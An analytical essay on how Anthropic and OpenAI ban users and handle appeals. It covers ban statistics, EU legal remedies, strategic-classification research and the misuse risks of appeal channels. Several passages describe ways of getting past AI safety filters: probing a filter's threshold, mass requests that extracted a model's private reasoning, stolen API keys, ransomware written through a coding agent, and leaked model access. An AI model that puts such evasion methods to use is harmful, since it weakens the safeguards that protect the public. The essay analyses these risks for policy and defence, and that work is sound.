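Anthropic bans people for repeated violations of its Usage Policy, for other breaches of its terms, and for creating an account in a place it does not serve. To appeal, a banned user logs in to claude.ai with the banned account and fills out a form. The user can also export their data, although Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has put a whole organization on hold for unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing can click a button to request a review. Someone who has received a warning but not a ban can contest it by email.

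OpenAI puts an appeal link in the email announcing the deactivation and has a separate form for people who cannot find that email. It asks for the account ID and any context that helps explain how the person used the service. Neither company commits to a deadline for its decision.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may" tell users the reasons for its decision and "may reassess" it after an appeal, but promises to reverse the decision if the appeal succeeds. In its 2024 report, OpenAI said that a human reviews appeals from people whose accounts it has closed.

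### A recruiter banned for "Cyber Abuse"

tanwe, in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, described working in cybersecurity recruiting and losing a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". By this account, tanwe had pasted candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them for jobs in offensive security. The résumés contained terms like "exploit development" because the candidates had done such work for clients who authorized it. OpenAI rejected the appeal and wrote that it would not consider another. Other users had quoted the same sentence from their own rejections, so tanwe concluded that no human had read the appeal.

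This is only the user's side. A standard sentence doesn't prove that nobody read the appeal, since a human reviewer can send a template too. OpenAI replied publicly but moved the case to a private support ticket, so the outcome is unknown.

The story is plausible, since a filter can also react to text the user did not write. A recruiter cannot remove the words that trigger a filter from a résumé and still judge whether the candidate is qualified. An appeal can include evidence that was not in the chat, but this helps only if someone reviews it. The user tanwe offered the job postings, recruiting records and proof of owning the account's domain.

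A reviewer can also uphold a ban that resulted from a technical fault. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that an issue had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) dates the incident to June 5 and lists it as resolved in under three hours. But about a week after the bug, rvarella wrote in *Account Deactivated* that appeals were being denied without explanation. OpenAI asked people still locked out to open a support ticket. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, someone replying to a frustrated user acknowledged that their appeal might have gone through before the fix.

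### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The last two columns of the table are calculated from the company's rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned bans per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
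| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

From late 2025 to early 2026, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from roughly 1 in 30 to more than 1 in 10.

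Anthropic does not explain the increase in bans. In August 2025, it described the bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy (Anthropic, 2025). By January 2026, it had added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic also began counting more types of bans when it changed the wording, the figures before and after the change are not comparable. But it already used the new wording with the figure of 1.45 million bans for late 2025, so the change does not explain the jump that followed.

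The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that its reviewers became more lenient. It could also reflect a surge in bans that were easy to overturn, such as those on people who could prove they lived in a supported country.

### Why these figures are not error rates

The last row does not establish what share of its bans Anthropic gets wrong, whether 11% or 0.4% (42,000 overturned out of 11.4 million). The totals combine safety violations with other breaches of the terms and accounts from unsupported regions, so they are of little use for judging safety filters in particular. The three counts for a period also don't cover exactly the same people, since someone banned in June may appeal in July.

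The larger problem is that many wronged users never appeal. A person with a free account may just switch to another chatbot. Let W be the number of wrongful bans, a the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and r the share of those appeals that succeed. If Anthropic overturns only wrongful bans, then

overturned bans = W × a × r,

so W = overturned bans / (a × r).

If half of wrongly banned users appeal and 80% of them win, the 42,000 overturned bans imply 105,000 wrongful ones, or 0.9% of all bans. If only 10% appeal and half of them win, the same 42,000 imply 840,000 wrongful bans, or 7.4%. The published figures are consistent with both cases. The 0.4% would be the true rate of wrongful bans only if every wrongly banned user appealed and won.

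Even that is not a firm minimum, because a company may restore an account as a second chance to someone who did break the rules. Reviewing a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and publishing the results separately for each ban reason would give a better estimate. OpenAI already has human raters check samples of its automated systems' decisions, but its 2024 report does not give the error rate they found for account closures.

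OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no worldwide totals for bans or appeals. For the first half of 2026, it lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 620 government requests for user data other than content. OpenAI reports complaints from EU users separately.

Social media offers a rough comparison. According to Automattic's *Report Appeals*, Tumblr approved 43% of appeals from EU users in early 2025, and another 19% were duplicates. These appeals covered single posts as well as accounts, and reinstating a post is a smaller decision than restoring a banned user, so the difference does not prove that Anthropic is too strict.

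### Which European laws might help

Five provisions of EU law could matter to a blocked or banned user:

| Provision | What it offers | Account ban | Single blocked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A statement of reasons | Yes, if the chatbot counts as a hosting service, which is disputed | Probably not |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A free complaint to the company | Only if the service counts as an online platform, which is disputed | Probably not |
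| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | Review by an outside body | Same as Article 20 | Probably not |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Human review of some automated decisions | Possibly, if no human was meaningfully involved and the effect is serious | Rarely |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI | No | No |

The *Digital Services Act* (DSA; European Parliament and Council, 2022) is the EU's main law on content moderation. In *Fair Moderation Process*, Husovec (2024) explains how the law's procedures work together.

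Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. When such a service closes an account, or suspends all or part of the service, because of information the user provided, it must tell the user which facts it relied on, which rule it applied, and how to challenge the decision. Where relevant, it must also disclose its use of automation. The duty applies even to very small companies, but it doesn't cover mass commercial spam or users whose contact details the company lacks.

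Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. The company must give reasons for its answer, and qualified staff must oversee the decision. Husovec argues that companies should keep disputed content until the complaint period ends, because they could not otherwise reverse their decision. Article 20 covers only online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' information to the public, and it exempts small firms.

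A company subject to Article 17 would have to explain to a user in tanwe's position why résumés counted as cyber abuse. Under Article 20, it could not uphold the ban without giving reasons.

Article 21 lets users of the same platforms take a dispute to an independent out-of-court body, whose decisions don't bind the company. Dawn reported that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025. More than 3,300 were within its scope, and it had decided about 1,500 of them. It could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes because YouTube did not send it the content. A body that reviewed chatbot bans would face the same difficulty if the company withheld the conversation and the banned user could not export it.

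### Whether a chatbot is a hosting service

Chatbots do not fit these categories well. According to Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) in *Between search and platform*, Hacker and colleagues argue that a language model cannot be a hosting service because the model, not the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the answers but not for the prompts. Users write the prompts and implicitly ask ChatGPT to store them, because they expect to find and continue earlier conversations.

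On this view, ChatGPT is a hosting service and owes banned users an explanation under Article 17. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which make users' content available to the public, and private chats are not public. Even a conversation that a user shares by link does not count as public, since other people can't search for it within ChatGPT. The strongest argument for treating ChatGPT as an online platform is based on custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that paying users can build and publish for others.

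A ban on the whole account removes both the user's private chats and their ability to publish custom GPTs. A banned user could therefore argue that Article 20 applies even if the offending text was in a private chat. The argument is weaker for a developer who uses a model only through an API and publishes nothing on the company's own service.

In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the law scholar Joan Barata doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the main categories in the Digital Services Act (DSA). A 2026 article on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, agrees that the law is a poor fit for generative AI but argues that applying it would still have practical benefits.

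The reason for a ban can also affect whether Article 17 applies. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, which reproduces the text, the article covers restrictions imposed because "the information provided by the recipient" is illegal or breaks the company's terms. A ban for signing up from an unsupported country has little to do with what the user wrote. But Husovec reads the law's definition of content moderation broadly enough to include users' behavior, so Article 17 might cover some of these bans.

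The same wording is an obstacle for someone with a single blocked answer. The model wrote the text that the filter withheld, so the company has not hidden anything the user provided. The user could argue instead that the company suspended part of the service because of the prompt. A broad reading has some support, since Husovec counts even reduced speed as a restriction of service, and OpenAI classifies warnings as suspensions in its EU reporting. But the argument seems weak, because a user who can send another request immediately still has the service.

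### What OpenAI and Anthropic treat as covered

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT itself, its search function, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. OpenAI acknowledges that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 but does not specify which. Its report for 2024 covered the closure of ChatGPT accounts for content violations. That report's list of typical moderation measures included disabling a shared link and removing a custom GPT from the store, but not blocking an answer.

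Anthropic takes a narrower approach. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), an overview of its filing for May to December 2025, says the DSA applies to "some aspects" of Claude.ai but does not list them. For the covered services, it mentions blocking illegal or prohibited web addresses in search results and acting against accounts that break the rules. Anthropic describes Claude's training and prompt classifiers separately, as protections that also apply to parts of the service outside the DSA. This suggests that Anthropic does not consider an ordinary filter block a moderation decision under the law, although it does not say so directly.

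The overview gives no figures for complaints, but Anthropic says its full report covers complaint handling for the features within the DSA's scope. A banned user in the EU can still use the ordinary appeal form, but the overview does not establish that every Claude ban gives the user the rights in Articles 20 and 21.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine", a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, ChatGPT's search function averaged about 185.6 million monthly EU users in the six months to September. Anthropic put its own services well below 45 million in the six months to October 2025.

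The new duties start in January 2027. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains that OpenAI will have to assess every year the risks its service poses to society, and again before it launches features likely to critically affect those risks. It will also have to share data with approved researchers.

ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act gives banned users no new right to complain, because the Commission designated it as a search engine and Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms. It is also unclear how far the designation reaches. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based on the search function, while many people use ChatGPT without searching the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must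 include in its risk assessment.

The designation could still help blocked users as a group. OpenAI must assess risks to fundamental rights, which under EU law include the freedom to receive information. A filter that wrongly withheld health information from many people could therefore belong in the assessment. Researchers might also request data on how often this happens.

### Automated decisions under data-protection law

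Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions a company makes about a person solely by automated means, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. This restriction does not depend on whether a chatbot hosts anything. A company can still make some of these decisions, for example when a contract with the person requires it. It must then let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

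Losing an account could be significant for a freelancer whose work depends on it, but probably not for someone who used a free chatbot twice a month. A single blocked answer will rarely be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The article also protects only individuals, so an organization whose account is on hold cannot use it.

It is harder to establish from outside whether a ban is solely automated. According to OpenAI's 2024 report, the violations that can lead to account closure typically come from manual review, but an automated system counts them and can close the account. OpenAI could argue that humans made the important judgments, and a user could reply that no human decided that the violations together justified a ban.

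Anthropic bans so many accounts that it probably relies heavily on automation. Reviewing each of the 11.4 million bans in early 2026 for one minute would have taken 190,000 hours, or about 190 people working full time for six months. A large company could do that, but a one-minute review might not count as meaningful human involvement. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic in some cases where drivers had lost their accounts over suspected fraud.

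Article 22 would mainly guarantee that a banned person gets a real appeal. A company that has a human read each appeal with an open mind may already do most of what the article requires.

### Why the AI Act does not fill the gap

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems directly, but it does not address content moderation or freedom of expression, according to *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a study of chatbot moderation around elections.

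Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The act lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The list does not include deciding who may use a chatbot or filtering its answers.

Hiring is on the list. If the work of the recruiter in tanwe's case fell under EU law, a rejected candidate might be entitled to an explanation from the recruiter of how ChatGPT had influenced the decision. The recruiter could not use the same article to ask OpenAI why screening those résumés had led to a ban.

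## How appeal channels change the risk of misuse

People whom a filter rightly blocked can also appeal. A company that restores a cybersecurity recruiter's account may also restore the account of a criminal who tells a similar story. Verification programs carry the same risk, so this section uses "channel" to mean any process in which a company reviews a person or a block and may then allow more.

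### How a channel can increase misuse

A reviewer may believe a user who is lying. In an appeal over one blocked answer, that user gets only that answer, but in a verification program they get relaxed filters for every request until the company notices.

An appeal can help an attacker even when it is rejected, if the rejection explains too much. Suppose a filter scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks those above a secret threshold. An attacker who can adjust a request's score, but sees only whether it passes, can halve the range where the threshold might lie with each test. After ten tests, the attacker knows the threshold to within a thousandth. A rejection that states the score and the threshold makes these tests unnecessary.

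Real filters react to many features at once, which makes the search for a way past them longer but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 requests to find out which techniques would extract Claude's private reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. It could tell which ones worked from the outcomes alone, without any explanation from Anthropic.

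Criminals can also take over an account after its honest owner has earned approval. In another of the report's cases, attackers stole an organization's API key, the code that lets its software use Claude, and used it for about three weeks to attack others. SecurityBrief cites markets where criminals resell accounts and warns that whoever controls a stolen account can exploit its owner's trusted status.

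### How a channel can reduce misuse

When a reviewer grants an appeal, the company gains a labeled example of a request that the filter flagged but a person judged harmless. It can use such examples to retrain the filter, as Anthropic used new examples for its August 2026 biology filter. Fewer false alarms also make real misuse easier to find. In the opening example, the filter stopped 5,000 legitimate requests and 100 malicious ones a day. If retraining halved the false positives, investigators would find one malicious request in every 26 they checked instead of one in 51.

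Appeals are a biased sample of a filter's errors, because a professional who loses a day's work is more likely to appeal than a student who loses a homework answer. Attackers could also file appeals over borderline requests to teach the filter to allow them. A company should therefore retrain only on appeals that someone has checked.

An appeal channel may also keep legitimate users away from unfiltered tools, where the AI company can't see misuse. As an example of the demand for such tools, Anthropic's report describes a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers and reached Claude through resellers. Its developers worried that blocks were annoying their customers, so they made the platform send refused requests to a competitor's model. But these researchers worked in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, so no appeal would have given them access, and the case doesn't show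 that a better channel would stop blocked scientists from looking elsewhere.

### Gaming and real improvement

In computer science, the study of people who change their features to pass an automated test is called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) modeled it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and can then change their features, at a cost, before Jury decides. Jury wants the decision to be right for the *original* features.

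Hardt and colleagues illustrate gaming with a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts admitting children on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of unread books, which makes the number of books useless as a predictor.

In the model, acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1. Contestant therefore changes features x to y only if y gets accepted and

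c(x, y) < 2,

where c is the cost of the change. Jury can limit gaming by relying on features that are expensive to fake. For some kinds of cost, Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come close to the best possible accuracy. In general, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable.

The cost condition fits safety filters well. Rewording a request takes almost no effort, so a filter that depends on wording is easy to game. Changing the content can be much harder. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews and noted that a spammer loses a lot by deleting a link to malicious software, because the message no longer serves its purpose. The link is essential to the spammer's goal, but the code in an honest malware analyst's question is also essential to the analyst's.

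The idea of real improvement applies less easily to safety filters than to lending. A borrower who pays off debts becomes more likely to repay the next loan, but a chemist who rewords a harmless question does not reduce any risk, because the chemist posed none. Users can reduce the actual risk by accepting monitoring or asking for less. Submitting an identity document instead gives the company information it lacked.

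### When recourse produces more errors

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) examines whether recourse makes decisions better or worse across a whole population. In its model, a lender tells rejected applicants the smallest change that would get them accepted, and some make that change. In the compliant case, the change alters the applicant's chance of repaying, while in the defiant case it alters only how likely they seem to repay, much as taking cough drops before a Covid symptom check hides a cough without treating the infection.

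The main theorem shows that, under fairly general conditions, recourse increases the share of wrong decisions in both cases if the classifier was already as accurate as possible. The smallest sufficient change takes people just across the decision boundary, where the classifier is least certain. For example, a borrower may lower their chance of defaulting from 90% to 50%. That is real progress, but the lender's decision about them was 90% likely to be right before and is now only 50% likely to be right.

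In the paper's worked example, with two equally sized groups, the error rate rises from roughly 10% to 31%. Half of all applicants are rejected at first, and once they all move to the boundary, half of them are wrongly accepted. These account for 25 of the 31 percentage points, and the other 6 are errors among people the lender accepted from the start. In the defiant case the rate reaches 50%, because the lender accepts everyone and half of them won't repay. Error rates also rose in most experiments on real credit and census data, but fell for some of the less accurate classifiers.

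One assumption fits safety filters badly. For cosmetic changes, the theorem's formula for the increase in errors is

P(bad applicant gets recourse) − P(good applicant gets recourse),

counting only people whom the classifier rejected. Recourse is harmful if most of them deserved rejection, which is true of an accurate lender. It was not true of the filter in the opening example, where 50 of every 51 blocked requests were legitimate. Letting all of them through would cut the number of errors from 5,000 to 100.

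That would still be a terrible policy for a filter against biological weapons. Fokkema and colleagues count every error equally, so in their analysis helping one poisoner is as bad as delaying one student.

The theorem also applies better to advice on rewording, which changes the text the filter receives, than to appeals, where a reviewer can consider evidence the filter never had. Fokkema and colleagues suggest contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, as an alternative to recourse.

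They also found that a lender who expects applicants to fake a certain amount of improvement can raise its threshold by the same amount. The same people get loans as before, but some have to do extra work to get them. A filter that assumed everyone would claim to be authorized could similarly block honest defenders who didn't think to say they were.

### When both sides keep adapting

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) simulates this kind of adjustment over time. Lenders can be moderate or strict. Good borrowers can apply as they are or pay to strengthen their applications, while bad borrowers can fake an improvement cheaply or make a real one at a higher cost. Strategies with above-average payoffs become more common.

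One simulation began with an even mix of strategies. When moderate lenders couldn't detect faking and nobody offered recourse, all the lenders became strict, good borrowers paid to prove themselves, and bad borrowers faked. When strict lenders offered recourse, bad borrowers improved instead, but about 65% of lenders were still strict, so good borrowers kept paying. Other starting points led to cycles in which leniency encouraged faking, faking made lenders stricter, and strictness encouraged improvement again.

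Faster retraining did not always help lenders. In one setting without recourse, 30% of starting points led to moderate lenders who accepted fakers, and this rose to 52% when lenders adapted five times as fast.

Verification programs burden honest researchers, who buy security keys and collect certificates to do harmless work, much as recourse burdens good borrowers. But appeal channels probably don't reform bad actors the way recourse improves bad borrowers. A borrower mainly wants the money and may be willing to become creditworthy to get it, whereas an extortionist who gave up extortion would have no use for the access. Couto and colleagues also assume that strict lenders detect all faking after they offer recourse, which no AI company can promise to do.

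### A break-even calculation

Suppose 10,000 wrongly blocked people and 10 malicious ones apply to an appeal channel. Reviewers approve 90% of the wrongly blocked applicants and 5% of the malicious ones, so they help 9,000 people and approve 0.5 malicious applicants on average. The channel does net good unless one malicious approval does more than 18,000 times as much harm as one correct approval does good.

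In general, let G and M be the numbers of legitimate and malicious applicants, and α and β the shares of each that reviewers approve. The break-even ratio of harm to benefit is

(G / M) × (α / β).

In the example, the mix of applicants contributes a factor of 1,000 and the reviewers' skill a factor of only 18. If one applicant in 51 were malicious, as among the blocked requests in the opening example, the same reviewers would break even at 900. Knowing who applies is therefore at least as important to a company as having good reviewers.

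The next table shows variations on the example. Each row for a second or third attempt counts only the additional approvals from that attempt, assuming each review is independent of the last.

| Case | Legitimate people helped | Malicious users with access | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9,000 | 0.5 | 18,000 |
| Reviewers approve 50% of malicious applicants | 9,000 | 5 | 1,800 |
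| Second attempt after a rejection | 900 | 0.475 | about 1,900 |
| Third attempt | 90 | 0.45 | about 200 |
| Original example, plus theft of 1 in 1,000 approved accounts | 9,000 | 9.5 | about 950 |

Allowing retries quickly becomes less worthwhile, because most honest applicants have already left the pool and most malicious ones are still in it. A malicious applicant with a 5% chance of approval on each attempt has a 51% chance of at least one approval in 14 attempts. At one application a week, the shortest interval that Anthropic's program allows, 14 attempts take three months. In practice, a reviewer who can see the earlier rejections should be harder to fool. A company could also require new evidence for each retry, which an honest applicant can often supply.

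Theft matters even more in this example. If reviewers never approved a malicious applicant, the ratio in the last row would rise only to 1,000, whereas preventing nine in ten thefts would raise it to about 6,400. This supports OpenAI's demand for physical security keys, although these protect a person's sign-in and may not protect an API key stored in a company's software.

### Review costs and the value of access

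If a review costs a tenth of what a correct approval is worth, the 10,010 reviews cancel out the benefit of about 1,000 correct approvals, and the break-even ratio falls from 18,000 to about 16,000. For example, if a correct approval is worth $500 and a review costs $50, the channel does net good as long as the average malicious approval causes less than about $8 million in harm.

Approving an appeal increases the risk of misuse only if it enables harm that would not have happened otherwise. If an attacker could have got the same help from a model without filters, the approval changed little. The same is true of the benefit, since an honest user might have switched to that model too.

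The benefit can also be far more than $500. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave access to Mythos to organizations that secure critical software. These partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Finding a flaw makes no one safer until someone fixes it, and Anthropic selected these partners itself. But approving a single security team may do more good than sparing thousands of people a minor inconvenience.

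### When one approval could be catastrophic

Even a tiny chance of an enormous loss can push the average harm per malicious approval above $8 million. Suppose a malicious user of a biology model might contribute to a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. The channel breaks even if this happens after 1 in 125,000 malicious approvals. If the rate is 1 in a million, the channel produces about $4 million in benefits and $500,000 in expected harm. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $50 million.

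Nobody has data that could distinguish these cases. A company may also reasonably reject a gamble that does more good than harm on average if losing it would kill millions of people.

The calculation still helps distinguish between subjects. An appeal over license text or a child's metabolic disease can't enable harm on that scale, so almost any competent channel would do more good than harm. For research on dangerous pathogens, the result depends on an unknown probability, and a company has good reason to approve fewer people and monitor them more closely.

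### Scientists with real credentials

A verification program may admit people who intend harm even if it confirms that every applicant has a real laboratory job and a real project. Anthropic's September report is evidence of this risk, because the people in its five biology cases are working scientists. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm, and it withholds their names and countries.

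In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also help someone make a weapon. The application suggested that civilians would do the research at a military institute. A credential check would probably have confirmed that the researchers were virologists, but it couldn't have shown how the institute would use their results.

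Another researcher, in a credible institutional setting, spent weeks using Claude to plan and analyze experiments on bird flu in mammals. Filters kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that those models gave only limited, mostly clerical help. In another case, a reseller's customer got Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

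The remaining two researchers worked on venoms and toxins under state-supported programs, mostly for medical purposes. The filter mostly let them continue, because Anthropic had designed it to stop people from making *known* biological weapons. One of them asked Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports. This secrecy is suspicious, but a scientist protecting an unpublished discovery might do the same.

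A user's explanation in an appeal can be sincere and still be wrong. Anthropic cites the Soviet program Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A government can also give its own scientists real jobs, grants and letters of support, so an institution's documents prove little if the institution itself is the threat.

Andrew Weber, a former US defense official quoted in Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The published evidence better fits the account of Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who told Volz that the company did not know whether the virus research was meant for a weapon.

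Weber wants only trusted researchers to have access to such capable models. Anthropic similarly argues that a filter cannot reliably identify intent in technical dual-use work and that access should depend on the account, the institution and retained data. The cases support the criticism of filters more than they support the proposed solution. Anthropic investigated these accounts in detail and still could not determine the purpose of the research, so a reviewer with an application form is unlikely to do better.

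Judging people by their institution would also exclude a lot of harmless work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Cybersecurity credentials can also be misleading. One attacker in the report, whom Anthropic linked to an extortion group, claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic's verification program invites applications from researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, and this attacker might have had such a record.

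None of the five biology cases involved access gained through an appeal or a verification program. The researchers used resellers or disguised their location, and the operator of the platform in the first case regained access within days of a ban. Closing appeal channels would therefore not have prevented any of these cases.

### Abuse within verification programs

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a verified member using OpenAI's or Anthropic's cybersecurity program to carry out an attack. This is only weak evidence that the programs are safe. They are less than a year old, companies may not detect or disclose abuse, and victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used.

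Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos through August. But the original verification program relaxed safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models until October, according to Claims Journal, and the attackers in Anthropic's report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Mythos's clean record is therefore weak evidence about how the program's members behaved. Helton, a verified user, showed that misuse was possible by getting Claude Code to write ransomware in a test.

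The closest public case involved shared access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that members of a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview in April, on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used that person's credentials. The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

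David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable. Anthropic had admitted about 40 companies, which probably meant thousands of people. If 3,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing their access, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would do so. Vetting a company carefully does not remove this risk, because the company then chooses who uses the model.

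### Comparing designs

A company can reduce its errors in several ways, and some of them give attackers more to work with than others.

| Design | Effect on errors | What an attacker may gain |
|---|---|---|
| General reason, such as "cyber" | Honest people may fix the wrong thing | Little beyond the outcome |
| Exact trigger | Honest people know what to change | A guide to avoiding the filter |
| Human review | Can correct errors that outside evidence reveals | A chance to deceive the reviewer |
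| Release of one answer | Corrects one block | One answer |
| Temporary access | Prevents repeated blocks | Relaxed filters until the access ends |
| Logging | Helps the company find bad approvals | Sensitive records, if someone steals them |
| Limits on attempts | Some honest people give up | Fewer chances to test the filter |
| Independent audit | Measures both kinds of error | Little, if the auditors protect the details |

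Giving users only limited reasons for a block protects a filter less than it seems to. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust defense, because information leaks and outsiders can learn from outcomes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes. One possible factor is 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how well people remember old rules, so a γ of 0.9 can mean about ten times as many mistakes.

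This result weakens the case for secrecy but doesn't settle it, because Shao and colleagues assume that a perfect rule exists and that the decision-maker later learns the truth about each person. An AI company often never learns whether a blocked request was malicious.

A company can avoid much of the conflict between explaining its decisions and helping attackers by separating reasons about the applicant from reasons about the filter. For example, telling a firm that its certificate has expired does not help an attacker learn which requests get through. The company could tell only verified users exactly what triggered the filter, since they have more to lose if they misuse that information.

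Human review helps most when the reviewer can see something the filter couldn't, such as a recruiter's job postings. It helps less if that extra context is also ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating text or changing code, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context.

Narrow approvals limit the damage from a reviewer's mistake. For the warehouse officer's list of dangerous product combinations, a reviewer could read the blocked answer and release it without giving the officer access to anything else. A penetration tester who triggers the filter 20 times a day needs broader access, but the company can restrict it to certain tasks, as Anthropic's three tiers do, and set an end date. OpenAI similarly says its program has "controls that scale with risk".

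Revoking access works best against harm that builds up over time, and doesn't help if a single answer was enough to cause the harm. If a malicious user does equal harm each week, ending access after one week instead of a year prevents 98% of it. A company has to notice the misuse first, which is why logging matters. In the first biology case, the platform used a service with zero data retention to hide its customers' requests. But logs also expose the confidential work of honest users, so a company should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

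Rate limits would have slowed the lab that sent 12,000 requests. A limit of 20 blocked requests a day would have stretched that search to at least 600 days on one account if nearly all the requests failed. With 100 fake accounts, it would have taken six days. Limits therefore work better when they apply to a verified person or organization. A company should also set them high enough for a malware analyst who triggers the filter all day.

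So far, outside testing has mostly covered the models. For example, OpenAI gave US and UK government institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. An audit of an appeal channel would instead test the reviewers, by mixing realistic false applications and appeals with genuine ones whose correct outcome the auditors already know.

Even a small audit would give better figures than the invented ones in the break-even example. If reviewers approved 5 of 100 false applications, the 95% confidence interval for their true approval rate would be about 1.6% to 11.3%. With the same applicants as before, the break-even ratio would be between about 8,000 and 55,000. Though wide, this range would be enough to justify an appeal channel for most everyday blocks. Whether to offer one for pathogen research would remain unclear, because the size of the possible harm is far more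 uncertain than the reviewers' error rate.
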